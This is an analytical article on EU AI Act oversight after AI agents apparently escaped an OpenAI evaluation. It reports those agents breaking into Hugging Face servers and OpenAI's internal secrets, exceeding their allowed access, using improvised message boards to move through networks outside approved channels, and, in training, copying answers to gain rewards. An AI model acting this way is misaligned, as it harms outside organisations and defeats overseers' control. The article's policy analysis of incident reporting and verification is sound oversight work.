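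OpenAI found no sign that the models had a wider aim and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team had also noticed unusual activity.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which gave a fuller account of the damage. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. The research model was the main cause of the intrusion.

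Other developers reported similar cases. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Meta said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### What the tests had missed

Earlier tests had given a good indication of the models' skill. OpenAI pointed to work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step attacks on simulated networks. AISI's simulations left out some of the defences that real networks have, so it was uncertain whether the results would carry over. The break-in at Hugging Face, a real company with its own security staff, removed some of that doubt.

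The capability tests relied on the models staying inside the test environment. Red teaming of OpenAI's customer safeguards would not have exposed the problem either, because those testers look for ways a malicious user could get around refusals and filters. In the July incident, OpenAI's own staff had given the models a legitimate task and deliberately weakened the safeguards, and no malicious user was involved.

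A test for loss of control would have been more relevant. The Code already lists loss of control among the four risks every signatory must assess. A developer could write a scenario in which a model leaves its test environment to complete a task. The red team would then attack the environment, or let a model try to escape it, with harmless copies in place of the outside connections.

OpenAI already had warnings from its own operations. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

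The investigation also found a possible cause in training. In one run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their normal tools were missing or broken, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent gained access to the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. A score on a hacking benchmark wouldn't reveal this, and it might be too high if nobody noticed that the model had copied the answers.

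Calculating a failure rate from incidents requires the total number of comparable runs, which only the developers have. Three escapes in 300 runs would be a rate of one in 100, while three in 300,000 would be one in 100,000. The July test also ran without the usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would behave this way for ordinary customers.

Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. METR's later study at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

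METR called on companies to log incidents systematically and to routinely examine how the motives behind the most serious ones arose in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review these investigations.

### Reporting a serious incident

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI also notified the AI Office, but the public record doesn't show whether it did so before or after its blog post.

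Article 55 requires a provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more willing to report when they aren't sure the duty applies.

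Two other OpenAI incidents show how uncertain the duty is in practice. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. In the other, according to independent security researchers, agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged exploit attempt.

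Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. It adds that OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki incident either. But according to Cornelißen, the Commission told Reuters on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki. The Commission declined to say when that report arrived, so the public can't tell which account is right or whether OpenAI was late.

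Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. A narrow reading is defensible for the wiki case, because using someone's website as a message board without permission is a nuisance but hardly serious damage to property or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The RubyGems case is harder to judge because the company and the researchers disagree about what happened. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty to report.

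The reporting duty depends on harm, so it gives poor early warning. The signs that OpenAI saw in May and June had apparently hurt nobody outside the company, so it could plausibly have kept them to itself even if the AI Office's powers had already been in force. To get earlier warning, aviation regulators collect reports of near misses. A similar rule for AI would produce many trivial reports, but the AI Office would also see a pattern before anyone got hurt.

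### Whether the Act covers an escape

The Act's exemption for research, testing and development doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about what this means when a model escapes a test that was supposed to be contained.

A regulator could argue that the test became real-world testing once the models reached Hugging Face's servers. But the Act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to run the test in isolation. The lawyers Constantin cites think the Act doesn't cover such testing because of the exemption.

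GPT-5.6 Sol is an easier case for the AI Office than the research model, because OpenAI was already selling Sol by the time of the break-in. OpenAI has to assess and reduce Sol's systemic risks throughout the model's life, and it can't easily claim that its flagship product exists only for research. But the research model did most of the damage, and the AI Office has a weaker claim over that model unless it came from the same pre-training run as a product on sale.

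The Commission maintains that its law is strong enough. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the Commission says the Act makes companies assess and mitigate risks under threat of heavy fines or even bans. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers "to get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models. The Commission has not yet had to defend its reading of the exemption in court.

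### Who would do the checking

The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), but the Code's drafters wanted 100 for the Office's AI safety unit. They expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers, so 36 people amounts to between two and seven per provider.

METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks. The EU unit could run about 14 studies of that size at once if all its staff worked on nothing else, but they also have to read Model Reports, follow up on incidents and answer providers' questions. The unit seems able to do a few thorough evaluations a year, but probably not one for every new frontier model.

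The Office can draw on expertise beyond its own staff. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, with model testing among his subjects. The Office can also consult the scientific panel, which first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission. Article 92 lets the Commission bring in outside experts to evaluate a model.

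Outside evaluators would ease the staff shortage but might have a conflict of interest. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and several of them depend on developers for access to the models. A tester who wants to stay on good terms with a developer may hesitate to give the regulator a harsh assessment of it.

The Commission has also opened three channels for information from outside:

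- a complaint tool for anyone who wants to report a breach of the rules by a provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises
- a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers
- a channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models and suspect the model's provider of breaking the rules

The whistleblower tool could bring in the kind of evidence that was missing in July. People inside OpenAI knew about the agents' behaviour weeks before the break-in, and one of them could have told the Office. But the tool depends on an employee recognising a possible violation and being willing to report it. Neither the complaint tool nor the channel for other companies would help much with a problem that only the developer's staff can see.

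### The dispute over self-declaration

In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter about enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify the training compute and evaluation results that providers declare, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

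*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement had already grown by early October. Virkkunen replied that the Act is a strong basis for dealing with AI agents and that the EU will keep enforcing it. She told those who fear that regulation holds back innovation that good rules build the trust innovation needs. Neither point addresses verification directly. The November questions also leave the AI Office dependent on the companies' answers, although the companies now risk a fine if they mislead it.

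The developers have expressed their views on verification in disputes about other subjects. OpenAI said that its stricter controls after the break-in came "at the cost of research velocity", and independent checks that delayed a release would be much more expensive. Anthropic defended its redactions in METR's study by saying that the details could help competitors, but that argument is much weaker against sharing them with the AI Office than against publishing them.

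The companies have also preferred voluntary cooperation, which has worked unevenly. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access before the law required it, while Anthropic declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly objecting to the short notice. The Commission warned at the time that it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have helped, even though the Commission had announced no formal demand, but the timing doesn't prove it. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already talking to both companies in July.

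The AI Office could check a Model Report by rerunning only some of its tests. If one of 20 evaluation results is wrong and the Office reruns five evaluations at random, it has a 25% chance of including the wrong one. That is low for finding an honest mistake, but a company thinking of exaggerating a result would have to consider the same odds of being caught, fined and losing its credibility on every later report. The reruns would be useful only if the Office had the version of the model that the provider tested, which for capability tests includes the version with the fewest safeguards.

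The letter makes a sound case for checking compute and test results, but such checks probably wouldn't have prevented the incidents it cites. The models would still have escaped even if OpenAI had reported its training compute and hacking scores accurately. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would need to see the company's internal alerts and what staff did about them. The November question about the number of incidents is a step towards that, but for now the AI Office has to trust OpenAI and Anthropic to count them.
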